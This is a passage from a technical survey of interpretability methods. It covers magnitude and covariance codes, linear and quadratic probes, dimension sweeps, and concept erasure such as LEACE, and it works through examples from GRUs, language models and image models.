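h′ = h + s_j ⊙ (e_new − e_old),

where e_old and e_new are vectors for the two symbols and s_j is the scale for the position. They learned the symbol vectors from scratch for this purpose, along with g, γ, β and b, each of which has one number per coordinate of the state. Setting γ to 0.4, g to 2.5 and the other two to zero gives the scales in the toy example: 1, 0.4 and 0.16.

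At size 64, the edit produced the right sequence in 87% of cases, compared with 1% for the pair swap. At size 48, the edit was right in 83% of cases.

As a control, the researchers fixed γ and β at 1 and learned only the other parameters, and accuracy fell to 0.21. This shows that the edit needs a learned scale, but not that the scale has to shrink exponentially. It doesn't even show that a constant scale would fail, because with β = 1 the scale still changes by the same amount at every position. Fixing β at 0 would have been a cleaner test of whether position matters.

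The edit also differs from an ordinary interchange intervention because it copies nothing from a source's hidden state. The researcher supplies the old token, the new token and the position. Csordás and colleagues show that the result is the same as decoding the state into a list of token vectors, swapping one entry and summing the list. But those vectors come from the edit's own table, so the experiment tests whether the network responds to a change of this form, not whether a real source state contains the same vector.

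### Why a probe gap would not have raised the alarm

A researcher who began with probes would probably have missed the code in the small networks. Csordás and colleagues designed the "step-by-step" probe in the table for the magnitude code. A small classifier picks out the dominant token, the probe subtracts that token at a learned scale, and the classifier runs again on what remains.

| Hidden size | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
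|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.31 | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| MLP probe | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.55 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Step-by-step probe | 0.92 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The size-64 network repeats the sequence, so its state must contain it. Yet both probes scored so low that a researcher would naturally have concluded otherwise, and the gap between them was three points. The gap was largest at size 128, at 24 points, even though the linear pair swap worked about half the time there. Ranking these networks by probe gap would therefore give the wrong order for how nonlinear their codes are.

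The MLP failed even though an MLP can in principle compute any of these tokens from the state. The toy example shows how hard this is, since the coordinate for M takes eight values across all sequences of three tokens.

| Coordinate for M | 0 | 0.16 | 0.4 | 0.56 | 1 | 1.16 | 1.4 | 1.56 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the first token M? | no | no | no | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Is the second token M? | no | no | yes | yes | no | no | yes | yes |
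| Is the third token M? | no | yes | no | yes | no | yes | no | yes |

One threshold is enough to read the first token, but the second takes three and the third takes seven. The number roughly doubles with each position, reaching 511 for the ninth. A probe that predicts the whole sequence at once has to learn all those thresholds, while the step-by-step probe only has to find the largest coordinate at each step. The real networks spread their tokens over 64 coordinates, so these exact counts don't apply, but later tokens should be harder to read for the same reason.

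This suggests an easy check, which is to report the probe's accuracy at each position separately. The reported scores appear to count a sequence as correct only if every token is correct, since a score of 0.01 is below the 3% expected from guessing a single token out of 30. A probe can score low on this measure and still recover much of the information. If its errors were independent, getting 1% of six-token sequences right would mean getting about 46% of the individual tokens right. In a magnitude code, a linear probe should read the first token well and do worse at each later position. Per-position scores might have revealed that pattern even though the whole-sequence scores were near zero.

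### The edit also works on linear codes

The edit designed for the magnitude code scored 0.95 at size 512 and 0.94 at size 1,024. In these networks, each token has its own linear subspace, and the single-token swap had already scored 0.91 and 1.00. If Csordás and colleagues had tried only the magnitude edit, they would have had no reason to think that small and large networks store the sequence differently.

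They suggest an explanation. At every size, the gates start open and close in order as the sequence goes on. The edit has a separate scale and decay rate for each coordinate, and with enough coordinates it can combine these to imitate gates that close sharply. If the scale for some position is near zero in most coordinates, the edit changes only the remaining few, which is much like editing a subspace.

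The step-by-step probe isn't specific to the magnitude code either. It scored 0.96 on the size-64 networks without feedback, where the linear pair swap had worked.

What does distinguish the two codes is how the methods compare across networks of the same size.

| Size 64 | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Token-pair swap | 0.01 | 0.95 |
| Magnitude edit | 0.87 | 0.41 |
| Linear probe | 0.01 | 0.89 |

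The pair swap works only on networks without feedback, and the magnitude edit works much better on networks with feedback. So at this size, the swap is strong enough to find a linear code, and the edit isn't so flexible that it fits any network, which is a concern that the proof by Sutter and colleagues raises about unrestricted alignment maps. At size 1,024, the comparison is useless because both methods score at least 0.94 on both kinds of network.

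The comparison also shows that a lack of room, the explanation Csordás and colleagues give, can't be the only reason the small networks learned this code. Nine positions and 30 symbols make 270 combinations, far more than 64 coordinates can easily keep apart, while a magnitude code needs only 30 directions. But the networks of size 64 without feedback solved the task perfectly with pair subspaces. Feedback also matters, because it lets the network remove each token after producing it. When the researchers trained a new GRU decoder to read the states of the size-64 networks, it scored 0.98 with feedback and 0.25 without.

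### In what sense is the code nonlinear?

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) describes these states as sums of vectors in which the direction stores the symbol and the order of magnitude stores the position. If that is right, each combination of symbol and position contributes a fixed vector, so the same shift changes K to T at the second position in every sequence. In the four-value example, no fixed shift worked.

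In that case, the tokens are linearly represented but not linearly accessible, as can happen under superposition. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) cites the GRU result as a case where linear readouts fail. A magnitude code is an extreme form of crowding, in which the vectors for one symbol at different positions are nearly parallel rather than slightly overlapping.

The code still counts as a nonlinear encoding, since no subspace separates the second token from the first. But because the code is additive, someone who knows the position, the old token and the new one can make the edit with a single addition. Only reading the old token requires a nonlinear procedure. *From Flat to Hierarchical* turns the same idea into a general search tool, a sparse autoencoder that finds one feature, subtracts it and then looks for the next in the remainder. Its main tests used synthetic data and vision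 models, so we don't know how well it would work on these GRUs.

### How far the result extends

According to Csordás and colleagues, the code suits a network that has to recall a sequence in order or in reverse, but not one that has to look up, say, the fifth item directly. They tested only GRUs on one artificial task, and they found other solutions at all but the two smallest network sizes. They suspect, but didn't test, that other networks could learn something similar, including large language models, which have to fit an enormous number of features into a limited activation vector. Lee and colleagues list the code among the counterexamples to the strong linear representation hypothesis, but cite it only for GRUs.

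Numerical precision sets another limit. In the toy model, the ninth token has a scale of 0.4⁸, or about 0.0007. In the 16-bit format that the researchers mention, representable values between 1 and 2 are about 0.008 apart, so adding the ninth token to a coordinate in that range would not change it. The researchers found that networks still learned the code easily in this format, possibly because the networks store many redundant copies across coordinates. Nobody has worked out how long a sequence such a code can hold.

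The most direct follow-up, *Binding Phoneme Identity to Position in Neural Models and the Human Brain* (Momeni, Fried and colleagues, 2026), tested the idea on real words. It used a long short-term memory network (LSTM), another recurrent design, that other researchers had trained to repeat 30,000 English words. The network reads each word as a series of phonemes, or speech sounds, and has to track their order to tell /gum/ from /mug/. Its state changed most when it read the first phoneme and less at later positions, as the magnitude code predicts. In untrained networks, the size of the change was the same at every position, so the decline was learned.

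The directions fit less well with the idea that magnitude alone encodes position. A given phoneme moved the state in similar directions at neighboring positions and in close to perpendicular directions at distant ones, whereas a code based only on magnitude would keep the direction the same everywhere. Momeni and colleagues therefore proposed a "spiral" code, in which the direction also turns by a fixed angle at each step. They compared edits that replaced one phoneme in a word, and again counted only outputs that were entirely correct.

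| Edit | Real word to invented word | Invented word to real word |
|---|---|---|
| Single-phoneme subspace swap | 0.000 | 0.102 |
| Phoneme-pair subspace swap | 0.173 | 0.227 |
| Magnitude edit | 0.631 | 0.901 |
| Magnitude and rotation | 0.723 | 0.927 |

The spiral's advantage came mostly from the fourth position onward, where the magnitudes have become small and hard to tell apart. The spiral may also apply to the GRUs. The edit that Csordás and colleagues used scales each coordinate separately, which can change a vector's direction as well as shrink it, so the edit's success doesn't show that the direction stayed fixed.

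The edits also don't establish the exact form of the code. A version in which the scale changed linearly with position, with no exponential term, scored 0.658, while the full formula scored 0.650 in the same comparison. Learning a separate scaling vector for every position, with no formula connecting them, scored 0.773, so the spiral misses part of the pattern.

The linear swaps also failed less clearly here than in the GRUs. When both the original and the edited word were real English words, the single-phoneme swap scored 0.568 and the pair swap 0.704 on the same network. The decoder has learned which sequences of sounds occur in English, so it may correct a slightly wrong state when the right answer is a familiar word. Momeni and colleagues also studied only one trained network and had no control, like the GRUs without feedback, to show that the swap could have succeeded.

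## What do tests with more dimensions and curved boundaries add?

The linear swaps that failed on the small GRUs could give each token as many coordinates as it needed, but standard DAS swaps a preset number, which may be too small for the variable. Repeating the search with more dimensions tests for this. If no number of dimensions works, a probe with a curved boundary can help find the shape of the encoding.

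### The dimension sweep

In a dimension sweep, the researcher trains DAS with 1 dimension, then 2, 4, 8 and so on, up to the full length d of the activation vector. The last run needs no training, because rotating the source's vector h_s, copying every coordinate and rotating back gives h′ = RᵀR h_s = h_s for any rotation R. This is the same as patching the whole vector, so success at full width is no evidence about how the variable is encoded.

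A swap can also succeed well before full width by carrying over much else along with the target. Each run therefore needs two scores. The target score is the share of swaps after which the target has the source's value. The preservation score is the share after which the other variables still have the base's values. Both should use only pairs in which the base and source differ in the target and in the other variables, because otherwise a swap that does nothing can count as a success. If the output doesn't reveal the other variables, independent probes can read them from the edited vector, as Canby and colleagues do to measure completeness and selectivity.

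Suppose the target variable fills r dimensions, the other variables fill m, and all of these dimensions are perpendicular. A swap gets both scores right if it includes all of the target's dimensions and none of the other variables' dimensions, which is possible at any width from r to d − m.

| Code for the target | Target score | Preservation score |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, 1 dimension | High from width 1 | High until the swap has to include other variables |
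| Linear, r dimensions | Partial below width r, high from r | High until the swap has to include other variables |
| Nonlinear, sharing a direction with another variable | High only if the swap includes that direction | Low whenever the target score is high |

These curves are idealized. In a large model with many variables in superposition, almost any extra dimension carries some information, so the preservation score will probably decline gradually instead of dropping at one width.

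Geiger and colleagues ran an early version of such a sweep on their equality task. In the first layer of a network with 16 neurons per layer, the IIA for the two equality relations was 0.88, 0.97 and 1.00 with intervention sizes of 1, 2 and 8. For a rival hypothesis, that the layer holds the identity of the first symbol, IIA stayed between 0.50 and 0.52, so larger interventions didn't help find a variable that the layer apparently doesn't hold separately.

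Adding dimensions didn't make up for the wrong layer either. In a second task, BERT judged whether one sentence follows from another that differs by a single word, such as "taxi" instead of "car". The hypothesis had two yes-or-no variables, one for whether the first word entails the second and one for whether the sentences contain a negation. As the intervention size grew from 64 to 256, the IIA rose from 0.96 to 1.00 in layer 9 but only from 0.65 to 0.67 in layer 7.

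Layer 9 also shows how a wide swap can mislead. When Geiger and colleagues searched there for the entailment variable alone, 64 of the 768 dimensions were enough for an IIA of 1.00, but 64 dimensions is a lot for a yes-or-no variable. They could then split this subspace almost perfectly (an IIA of 0.97) into one part for each word's identity. The network stored the two words there, and later layers could work out the relation between them. A wide subspace may hold the information needed to compute a variable instead of the variable itself, much as an MLP probe may compute its label from other information.

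Width also makes the search more likely to find something by accident. Geiger and colleagues ran DAS on untrained networks that performed at chance, and the IIA rose once the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input. A sweep therefore needs an untrained network as a baseline, and its scores should come from pairs that DAS didn't train on. The IIAs above come from training data and are the best of three runs, so they may be somewhat too high.

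### Why no width works in the four-value example

In the four-value example, z is −3, −1, 1 or 3, and the goal is to copy its magnitude from the source while keeping the base's sign. Suppose z is one coordinate of a longer activation vector, and take a base and a source that differ only in z. Any linear swap then produces

z′ = z_b + q(z_s − z_b),

where q is a fixed number that depends on the chosen subspace. It is 0 if the subspace misses z entirely, 1 if it contains the whole z direction, and something in between if it is tilted.

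Suppose the network treats z as small when its magnitude is below 2. With −3 as the base and 1 as the source, the result should be negative and small, so −3 + 4q must lie between −2 and 0, and q must lie between 1/4 and 3/4. With the roles reversed, the result should be positive and large, so 1 − 4q must exceed 2, and q must be below −1/4. No q meets both conditions. The width of the subspace affects the result only through q, so adding dimensions can't help. Replacing the rotation with another invertible linear map can't help either, because the result is still the base plus q times the source minus the base.

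Accuracy would still vary across the sweep, however. Swapping nothing or the whole vector scores 50%, while a tilted subspace with q between 1/2 and 3/4 gives the right result for 10 of the 16 pairs, or 62.5%, if the network also works with values between those it normally produces. No linear swap can do better, but a researcher might take the improvement as a sign that the search has nearly succeeded and keep adding dimensions.

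### Weekdays need two dimensions

Days of the week are the best-known case in which one dimension isn't enough. Suppose the seven days are evenly spaced around a circle, with Monday at (1, 0) and Wednesday at (−0.22, 0.97), and the network picks the day whose angle is closest. Copying only the first coordinate from Wednesday into Monday gives (−0.22, 0), whose angle is halfway between Thursday's and Friday's. By my calculation, copying along even the best single direction in the plane gives the day copied from in only 15 of the 42 ordered pairs of different days (36%), while copying both coordinates works for all 42.

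Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found such circles in real language models. They first had to distinguish a two-dimensional variable from two separate variables. They call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into parts that are statistically independent or that are never active together. Latitude and longitude could be independent parts, and separate directions for each breed of dog would never be active together. A circle can't be split either way, because each coordinate limits the possible values of the other.

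To find candidates, they grouped the directions learned by sparse autoencoders into clusters and looked for clusters that were hard to split. In GPT-2, the weekday cluster ranked ninth of 1,000. They then gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B 49 prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral answered 31 correctly and Llama answered 29.

The researchers trained a linear map from the top five principal components (the directions along which the activations vary most) to two numbers, cos(2πα/7) and sin(2πα/7), where α is the day's place in the week. To change the day, they set these two numbers to the new day's position on the circle and replaced everything else in the activation vector with its average. In early layers, this had almost the same effect as copying the entire vector from another prompt. It usually worked better than copying only the five principal components. When they moved the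 point to other places in the plane, the model's answer depended mainly on the point's angle.

This is good evidence that two dimensions are enough to change the day. Engels and colleagues compared the circle with five dimensions and with the whole vector, but not with a single direction, so the sweep is incomplete. The experiment also can't provide a preservation score, because the edit deliberately erases the rest of the vector.

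A probe can have the right number of dimensions and still fail. A circular probe trained on layer 8 of Mistral had almost no effect when used at layer 6 (an average logit difference of 0.029, where more negative values mean a stronger edit). A plane taken from the layer-8 autoencoder reached −2.32 at layer 6, so the circle was present there, but the probe had the wrong plane.

### What later work adds about the circle

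Engels and colleagues also reported that "very early on Monday" moved the activation toward Sunday and "very late on Monday" moved it toward Tuesday, as if the circle represented time continuously. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested this in Llama 3.1 8B and found something closer to seven separate states.

They moved the activation around the circle at a constant speed in layer 2 and measured how the later layers responded. The response changed mostly in the gaps between days. They also ran prompts such as "It was 3 pm on Monday" for 22 clock hours. Almost all the variation between hours (99.8%) lay outside the weekday plane. Within the plane, clock times turned the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, whereas neighboring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", turned the activation about as much as clock times did.

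An intervention supported the same conclusion. Moving the activation partway toward the next day hardly changed the model's predicted hour for an event. An equally large shift outside the weekday plane, in the direction that separates late from early, changed the prediction by one to two hours. Swapping the weekday plane should therefore leave the time of day nearly unchanged.

Gupta and colleagues found that uncertainty about the day varies mainly along the radius, toward or away from the center, and not between neighboring days. If the model uses that distance, the plane holds two variables, the day in the angle and the certainty in the radius. Swapping the plane would then copy both, and no smaller subspace would separate them. A sweep that checked only the day would miss the second variable.

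For finding the weekday, it doesn't matter whether the model has a ring or seven points, since both fit in a plane. Research in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread similarly describes how a language model's representation of position can be understood as either a family of discrete features or one curved feature. The number of features in a description can therefore differ from the number of dimensions a swap needs.

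### Why counting removed directions doesn't measure dimension

Another popular way to estimate a variable's dimension is to train a linear probe, remove its direction from the activations, train a new probe on what remains, and repeat until the probe fails. Researchers sometimes interpret the number of directions removed as the variable's dimension. *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension* (Jin, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proves that this number can change even when the information stays the same.

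Suppose S and N are independent, normally distributed numbers and the label is the sign of S. If the activation vector is (S, N), the probe finds the direction (1, 0). Removing that direction leaves only N, so the next probe fails and the count is one.

Now suppose the network stores the same information as (S + N, N). The best probe direction is (1, −1), which subtracts N to recover S. Removing this direction leaves the component along (1, 1), which is proportional to S + 2N. A new probe can predict the label from this component with about 65% accuracy, so the count rises to two. The label still depends on only one number, though, and a single edit that turns (S + N, N) into (0, N) removes it completely. Jin and colleagues proved that the count is two for any nonzero amount of mixing if the procedure continues until no trace of the label is left.

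The effect can be much larger in practice. The researchers repeated the test with a circular variable, stored as a sine and a cosine in a vector of four numbers, and removed two directions at each step. Without mixing, the procedure stopped after one step in all 20 runs with 4,000 examples. With mixing, it averaged 5.75 steps, even though they capped it at eight. Counting every removed direction as a dimension would give the variable more than 11 dimensions in a four-dimensional space.

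Jin and colleagues also tried this on V-JEPA2, a video model, with a probe for whether a hand is touching an object. After ten removals, the probe's AUC was 0.599 in the original coordinates and 0.791 after an invertible stretch of the activations. They conclude that the number of directions removed depends on the whole procedure, including its coordinates and stopping rule, as well as on the concept.

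Mixing can also make dimension sweeps misleading. In the vector (S + N, N), swapping the direction (1, −1) copies S correctly but also changes N, and swapping both coordinates replaces N entirely. A sweep that allows only rotations will find no width at which both scores are perfect, as in the four-value example, although this code is linear. Researchers should try a general invertible linear map, as Grant and colleagues did, before they take a failed sweep as evidence of a nonlinear code. In this example, the map would turn the vector back into (S, N) before the swap.

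### Finding the shape with a quadratic probe

If no linear map works at any width, a quadratic probe can suggest what to try next. It gives each activation vector x the score

s(x) = xᵀAx + wᵀx + b.

The last two terms are an ordinary linear probe. The matrix A holds the weights for squares and products of activations. With two activations,

xᵀAx = A₁₁x₁² + (A₁₂ + A₂₁)x₁x₂ + A₂₂x₂².

Only the sum of A₁₂ and A₂₁ affects the score, so we can make A symmetric by setting each of them to half that sum. *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?* (2025) uses a related probe, which takes two vectors and predicts whether they belong to the same object. Symmetry matters there because the answer shouldn't depend on which vector comes first.

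A symmetric matrix has a set of perpendicular axes q₁, q₂, … (its eigenvectors), each with a number λ₁, λ₂, … (its eigenvalue), such that

xᵀAx = λ₁(q₁·x)² + λ₂(q₂·x)² + …

The score is now a sum of squared positions along separate axes, each weighted by its eigenvalue, so the eigenvalues show which axes matter. In the four-value example, the score is 5 − z², which is positive exactly when B is 1. Its only axis is z, with an eigenvalue of −1.

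| Eigenvalues | Suggested code |
|---|---|
| One much larger than the rest | Magnitude along one direction |
| Several of similar size and the same sign | Distance from a center |
| Two of similar size and opposite signs | A product of two variables |

For example, the color of a disc in Othello-GPT is the product of ownership (m) and the player to move (p). This product can be written as m × p = ¼(m + p)² − ¼(m − p)², which gives one positive and one negative eigenvalue. A researcher who saw this pattern would have a reason to look for two linear variables and a better label.

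The pattern is only a clue, though. Since m and p are always 1 or −1, their squares are constant, and ½(m + p)² − 1 gives the same colors with a single positive eigenvalue. Which version the probe learns depends on its regularization. Stretching the activations also changes the sizes of the eigenvalues, although an invertible linear change of coordinates preserves the number of positive and negative ones. A safer approach is to check an important-looking axis directly by training a probe on only the squared position along that axis.

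Quadratic probes also use many features. A vector of 64 numbers has 2,080 squares and products, and one of 4,096 has about 8.4 million, so researchers usually need to reduce the number of dimensions first. They often keep the leading principal components, but these can miss a variable that lies in directions with little variance, so repeating the test with more components is worthwhile. A quadratic score can also change sign at most twice along any line. In the three-token example of the magnitude code, reading the second token takes three thresholds, so a quadratic probe on that coordinate would fail.

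### A text classifier with one nonlinear feature

BlueDot, an organization that teaches AI safety, ran a competition in 2026 called *Technical AI Safety Puzzle #1*. Entrants received a small classifier that predicts eight yes-or-no features of a short text, such as whether it mentions a food or contains a question. According to BlueDot, seven of the features are encoded linearly at a particular layer and one is not. Entrants had to find the nonlinear one and explain how the network represents it.

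The classifier turns each text into 384 numbers with a frozen sentence encoder and passes them through a five-layer MLP. The puzzle concerns the second hidden layer, which has 64 numbers. The network predicts all eight features with over 95% accuracy, so this layer must contain them in some form. In one entrant's published analysis, linear and MLP probes both had an AUC of at least 0.995 for seven of the features. For the eighth, "country", which records whether the text mentions a country, the linear probe scored 0.487 and the MLP probe 0.987.

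The entrant first tested whether "country" might be a combination of two other labels, such as "food or person, but not both". The entrant tried three Boolean combinations (and, or, exclusive or) of each of the 21 pairs of the other seven features. The best of these 63 combinations matched "country" in 51.2% of texts, no better than chance. This rules out simple combinations of the known labels, but not a combination involving a variable that nobody labeled.

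Assigning each text to the class with the nearer average activation was right 49.5% of the time, so the two classes are centered in about the same place. The length of the activation vector separated them better, with an AUC of 0.79. Texts that mention a country tended to have shorter vectors. This suggested that distance from a center matters, but not equally in all directions.

A quadratic probe on the top eight principal components then reached an AUC of 0.973. One of its eigenvalues was positive and seven were negative. The largest in magnitude, −8.47, was more than three times the size of the next. Its negative sign means the score for "country" falls as the activation moves away from the center along that axis, in either direction. Position along this axis alone gave an AUC of 0.944.

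The axis was nearly the same as the "food" probe's direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.87. No other feature's similarity exceeded 0.39. Using only the squared projection onto the food direction, the entrant got an AUC of 0.976 for "country", slightly higher than with the full quadratic probe. The two labels were almost perfectly independent in the data, with 365 to 386 texts in each of the four combinations, so "food" couldn't have served as a stand-in for "country".

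The layer therefore looks much like the four-value example, with "food" in the sign of one coordinate and "country" in its magnitude. Another entrant described the code as an exclusive or with "food", because multiplying the projection by the sign of "food" made "country" readable with 93% accuracy. The two descriptions match because multiplying a number by its own sign gives its magnitude.

This is one person's analysis of a network that BlueDot built to contain such a feature. It is a useful positive control for quadratic probes because it shows that the method can recover a nonlinear code where one exists, but it isn't evidence that ordinary training produces such codes. The analysis also reports no intervention, so by itself it doesn't establish that the network uses the information a probe can read.

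The four-value example suggests how to test that. Let u be the food direction, scaled to length 1, and let z be the activation's position along u, measured from the center. For a base and a source that differ in both features, the researcher would keep the base's sign, take the source's magnitude, and leave everything else alone:

h′ = h_b + (sign(z_b) × |z_s| − z_b)u.

If the network uses the magnitude to determine "country", its answer for "country" should switch to the source's value while "food" and the other six answers stay the same. Copying z outright should change "food" as well, and a shift of the same size in a random direction should change little. The layer's activations can't normally be negative, so the researcher should also check that the edit doesn't push any of them below zero.

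A third entrant ran a similar test with two dimensions. In this analysis, the angle in a plane encoded "food" and "sentiment", and the distance from the center encoded "country". Moving texts without a country toward the center switched the network's answer for "country" in 82.1% of cases, and moving texts with a country outward switched it in 99.2%. Each of the other seven answers changed in at most about 1% of cases. A small MLP probe predicted "country" with 94.7% accuracy using only one learned direction and 97.3% using two, so the single food axis captures most of the code but probably not all of it.

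## What does comparing layers add?

In the BlueDot classifier, a linear probe can't read "country" at the second hidden layer, but the network still gets "country" right more than 95% of the time. Its last step is a weighted sum of activations, much like a linear probe, so the network must turn its magnitude code into a linear one somewhere between the second hidden layer and the output. If linear probes were trained at every layer, their scores would rise from chance as this happens.

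When a nonlinear probe beats a linear one, the nonlinear probe may be doing the extra computation itself. But if a linear probe succeeds a layer or two later, the network has either done that computation or obtained the answer from somewhere else. In Othello-GPT, by contrast, linear probes for color did about equally badly in all eight layers, as we would expect if the network needs ownership and not color.

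### Conversion or fetching?

In a plain MLP, each layer receives only the previous layer's vector, so any information in a later vector must already have been in the earlier one. In a transformer, attention also brings in information from other positions. Suppose a linear probe at a verb's position can't decode the subject's grammatical number at layer 5 but decodes it easily at layer 7. The layer-5 vector may have held the number in a nonlinear code that layer 6 converted to a linear one, or attention may have brought the number from the subject's position, where it was linear all along. In the bracket networks that Sharma and colleagues trained, attention brought in the type of the open bracket from another position.

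A high nonlinear probe score at layer 5 makes conversion more plausible, but later layers might instead copy a cleaner version of the subject's number from another position. A patch can distinguish the two explanations. The researcher takes a base sentence and a source sentence whose subjects differ in number, then copies only the layer-5 vector at the verb from the source into the base, leaving every other position unchanged. After the network runs its later layers, the researcher applies a linear probe, trained on unpatched runs, to the verb's vector at layer 7.

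| Value the later probe reads | Likely route |
|---|---|
| The source's | The layer-5 vector supplied it, and later layers converted it |
| The base's | Later layers fetched it from other positions |
| Sometimes one, sometimes the other | Both routes contribute |

The researcher can check this with the reverse patch, which replaces every other position at layer 5 and leaves the verb's vector alone. The results should then be reversed. A patch from a source with the same subject number should leave the reading unchanged. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes a narrower patch, which replaces only a probe's subspace at one chosen layer and position. Replacing the whole vector is better here because the linear probe has failed at that layer, so its subspace probably doesn't hold the variable.

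Blocking a route gives similar evidence. *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment on models that answer questions about pictures. The researchers froze the vectors for the object being asked about from a chosen layer onward, so later layers couldn't change them. The models became less confident in the correct answer, even when the freezing began only in the final layers. To test for fetching, a researcher could instead block attention from the verb to all other positions between layers 5 and 7 and see whether the linear probe still succeeds.

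These tests are harder to interpret when a probe can find the variable at every position. *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail* (2026) studies models that answer questions about diagrams. The researchers took the positions where a probe did well, replaced their vectors with an average vector, and compared the damage with a control. In most layers of Qwen3-VL 8B, the probe for the number of edges in a diagram did well at every position. In those layers, the test and the control replaced the same vectors, so comparing them couldn't show whether the model used the information.

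### Recovery after an erasure

Another way to study conversion is to remove a variable's linear signal at one layer and see whether it returns in later ones. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) did this for part of speech in a language model, training new probes on every layer after the erasure. When the input included the word and the erasure was in one of the first seven layers, later probes lost only 5.7 to 12.7 points of accuracy. When the word was masked, erasing part of speech from the second layer left later probes only 32.7% to 42.1% accurate.

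The masked result suggests that much of the recovery came from the word itself. Erasing part of speech leaves much of the word's identity in place, and the model can use it to recompute that "walked", for example, is a verb. This is neither fetching nor converting a separate code for part of speech. The erasure also skipped the special markers at the start and end of the text, which left another route for recovery, though probably a minor one.

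*Amnesic Probing* used INLP, one of the linear methods that Canby and colleagues compared. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues found that in this kind of experiment, LEACE passes control tests that INLP fails. LEACE is also easier to analyze because we know exactly what it removes.

### Equal averages, different spreads

*LEACE* (2023) rests on a theorem about linear classifiers. No linear classifier can predict a label with a lower average penalty than a constant guess if, and only if, every class has the same average activation vector. LEACE makes the averages equal while changing the activations as little as possible, measured by the average squared change. For two classes, let d be the difference between their averages, μ the overall average, and Σ the covariance matrix, which records how much each coordinate varies and how each pair of coordinates varies together. The new vector is

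h′ = h − [g·(h − μ)] d, where g = Σ⁻¹d / (dᵀΣ⁻¹d).

The vector g acts as a linear probe for the class. It measures how far h lies along d, giving less weight to directions in which the activations vary a lot for other reasons. LEACE subtracts that multiple of d from h. Since g·d = 1, the difference between the class averages changes from d to d − d = 0.

This formula doesn't equalize the spread of the classes. In the four-value example, the small and the large values of z both average zero, so LEACE would have nothing to remove and B could still be read from z².

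In two dimensions, the classes can also differ in the direction of their spread. Suppose a layer holds three numbers, t, x and y, for each photograph. The number t is −1 if the background is land and 1 if it is water. The other two take the values in the table below, each equally often. Both x and y average zero for land and for water, so LEACE sets t to zero and leaves x and y alone. Both have a variance of 5 in each class, but their covariance is 3 for land and −3 for water, so the land photographs are spread mainly along a rising diagonal and the water photographs along a falling one.

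| Background | (x, y) | x + y | ReLU(x + y) | ReLU(−x − y) | Sum of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land | (3, 1) or (1, 3) | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Land | (−3, −1) or (−1, −3) | −4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Water | (3, −1) or (−1, 3) | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Water | (−3, 1) or (1, −3) | −2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

After the erasure, every linear probe has an AUC of 0.5, because each point has a mirror image in its own class. A quadratic probe would succeed, since x × y is 3 for land and −3 for water. The network's next layer can also separate the classes with two ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. If one unit receives x + y and the other receives −(x + y), their outputs sum to 4 for land and 2 for water, so a linear probe on that layer can tell them apart with a threshold at 3. Vision transformers usually use a smoother unit than ReLU, but the sum still grows with the size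 of x + y.

Erasure researchers treat this kind of leftover information as a practical problem. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, note that nonlinear probes can readily recover attributes such as gender after linear erasure. Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026), in *MANCE*, follow LEACE with a step called CovMatch, which deletes the two directions in which the class covariances differ most. They test erasers that include this step on 13 language models.

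CovMatch could also serve as a diagnostic. If the linear signal returns in later layers after LEACE alone but not after LEACE and CovMatch together, those layers probably recovered it from the covariances. The researcher would need to compare this result with the effect of deleting two random directions. In the example above, CovMatch would remove both x and y and leave nothing, but two directions are a small loss in a vector with thousands of coordinates.

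### A covariance code in an image model

Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, measured such a code in DINOv2, an image model. They trained it to tell landbirds from waterbirds, using pictures in which every landbird appeared on land and every waterbird on water. During training, they applied LEACE to the background at layer 9 and let all the network's weights change. They then tested how well several probes could identify the background in new pictures, where both kinds of bird appeared on both backgrounds.

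| Probe at layer 9, after the erasure | AUC |
|---|---|
| Original linear direction | 0.44 |
| New linear probe | 0.59 |
| Nonlinear probe | above 0.98 |

Both linear probes recovered within two layers. At layer 9, the average activations for land and water were equal, but the covariances had different orientations, as in the example. A nonlinear probe given only the two directions with the most variation still reached an AUC of 0.842.

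The new linear probe's AUC of 0.59 isn't necessarily a faint linear signal, because two classes can have equal average scores without the AUC being exactly 0.5, as *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out. Suppose one class always scores 0, and the other scores −1, −1 and 2 equally often. Both average zero, but the second class scores higher only a third of the time, so the AUC is 0.33. Reversing the signs gives 0.67. Averages that LEACE made equal on one set of pictures can also differ slightly on another.

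The measurement shows that a large network can carry a variable through a layer where linear probes barely detect it and make it linearly readable again soon afterward. But this code arose under an erasure that Fel and colleagues applied during training. Without the erasure, linear probes could read the background at layer 9. The result is a good positive control for layer comparison, but it doesn't measure how often ordinary training produces covariance codes.

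Fetching could also have contributed to the recovery. DINOv2 has a vector for each small patch of the picture as well as one that summarizes the whole, and many patches show the background. If the erasure acted only on the summary vector, later layers could have copied information about the background back into it from the patch vectors. The test pictures are well suited to the patching control because they show each bird on both backgrounds. A researcher could copy the erased layer-9 summary vector from a bird on water into the run for the same bird on land. If a linear probe two layers later then predicts "water", the information came from that vector.

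### An order for trying probes

Fel and colleagues sort probes into five levels, each keeping less of an original linear probe than the one before. They designed the levels to check whether a probe still works after further training, but the same order is also suitable for diagnosing a missed variable. For each level, the table gives the most natural interpretation if that level is the first to succeed.

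| Level | Probe | If this is the first to succeed |
|---|---|---|
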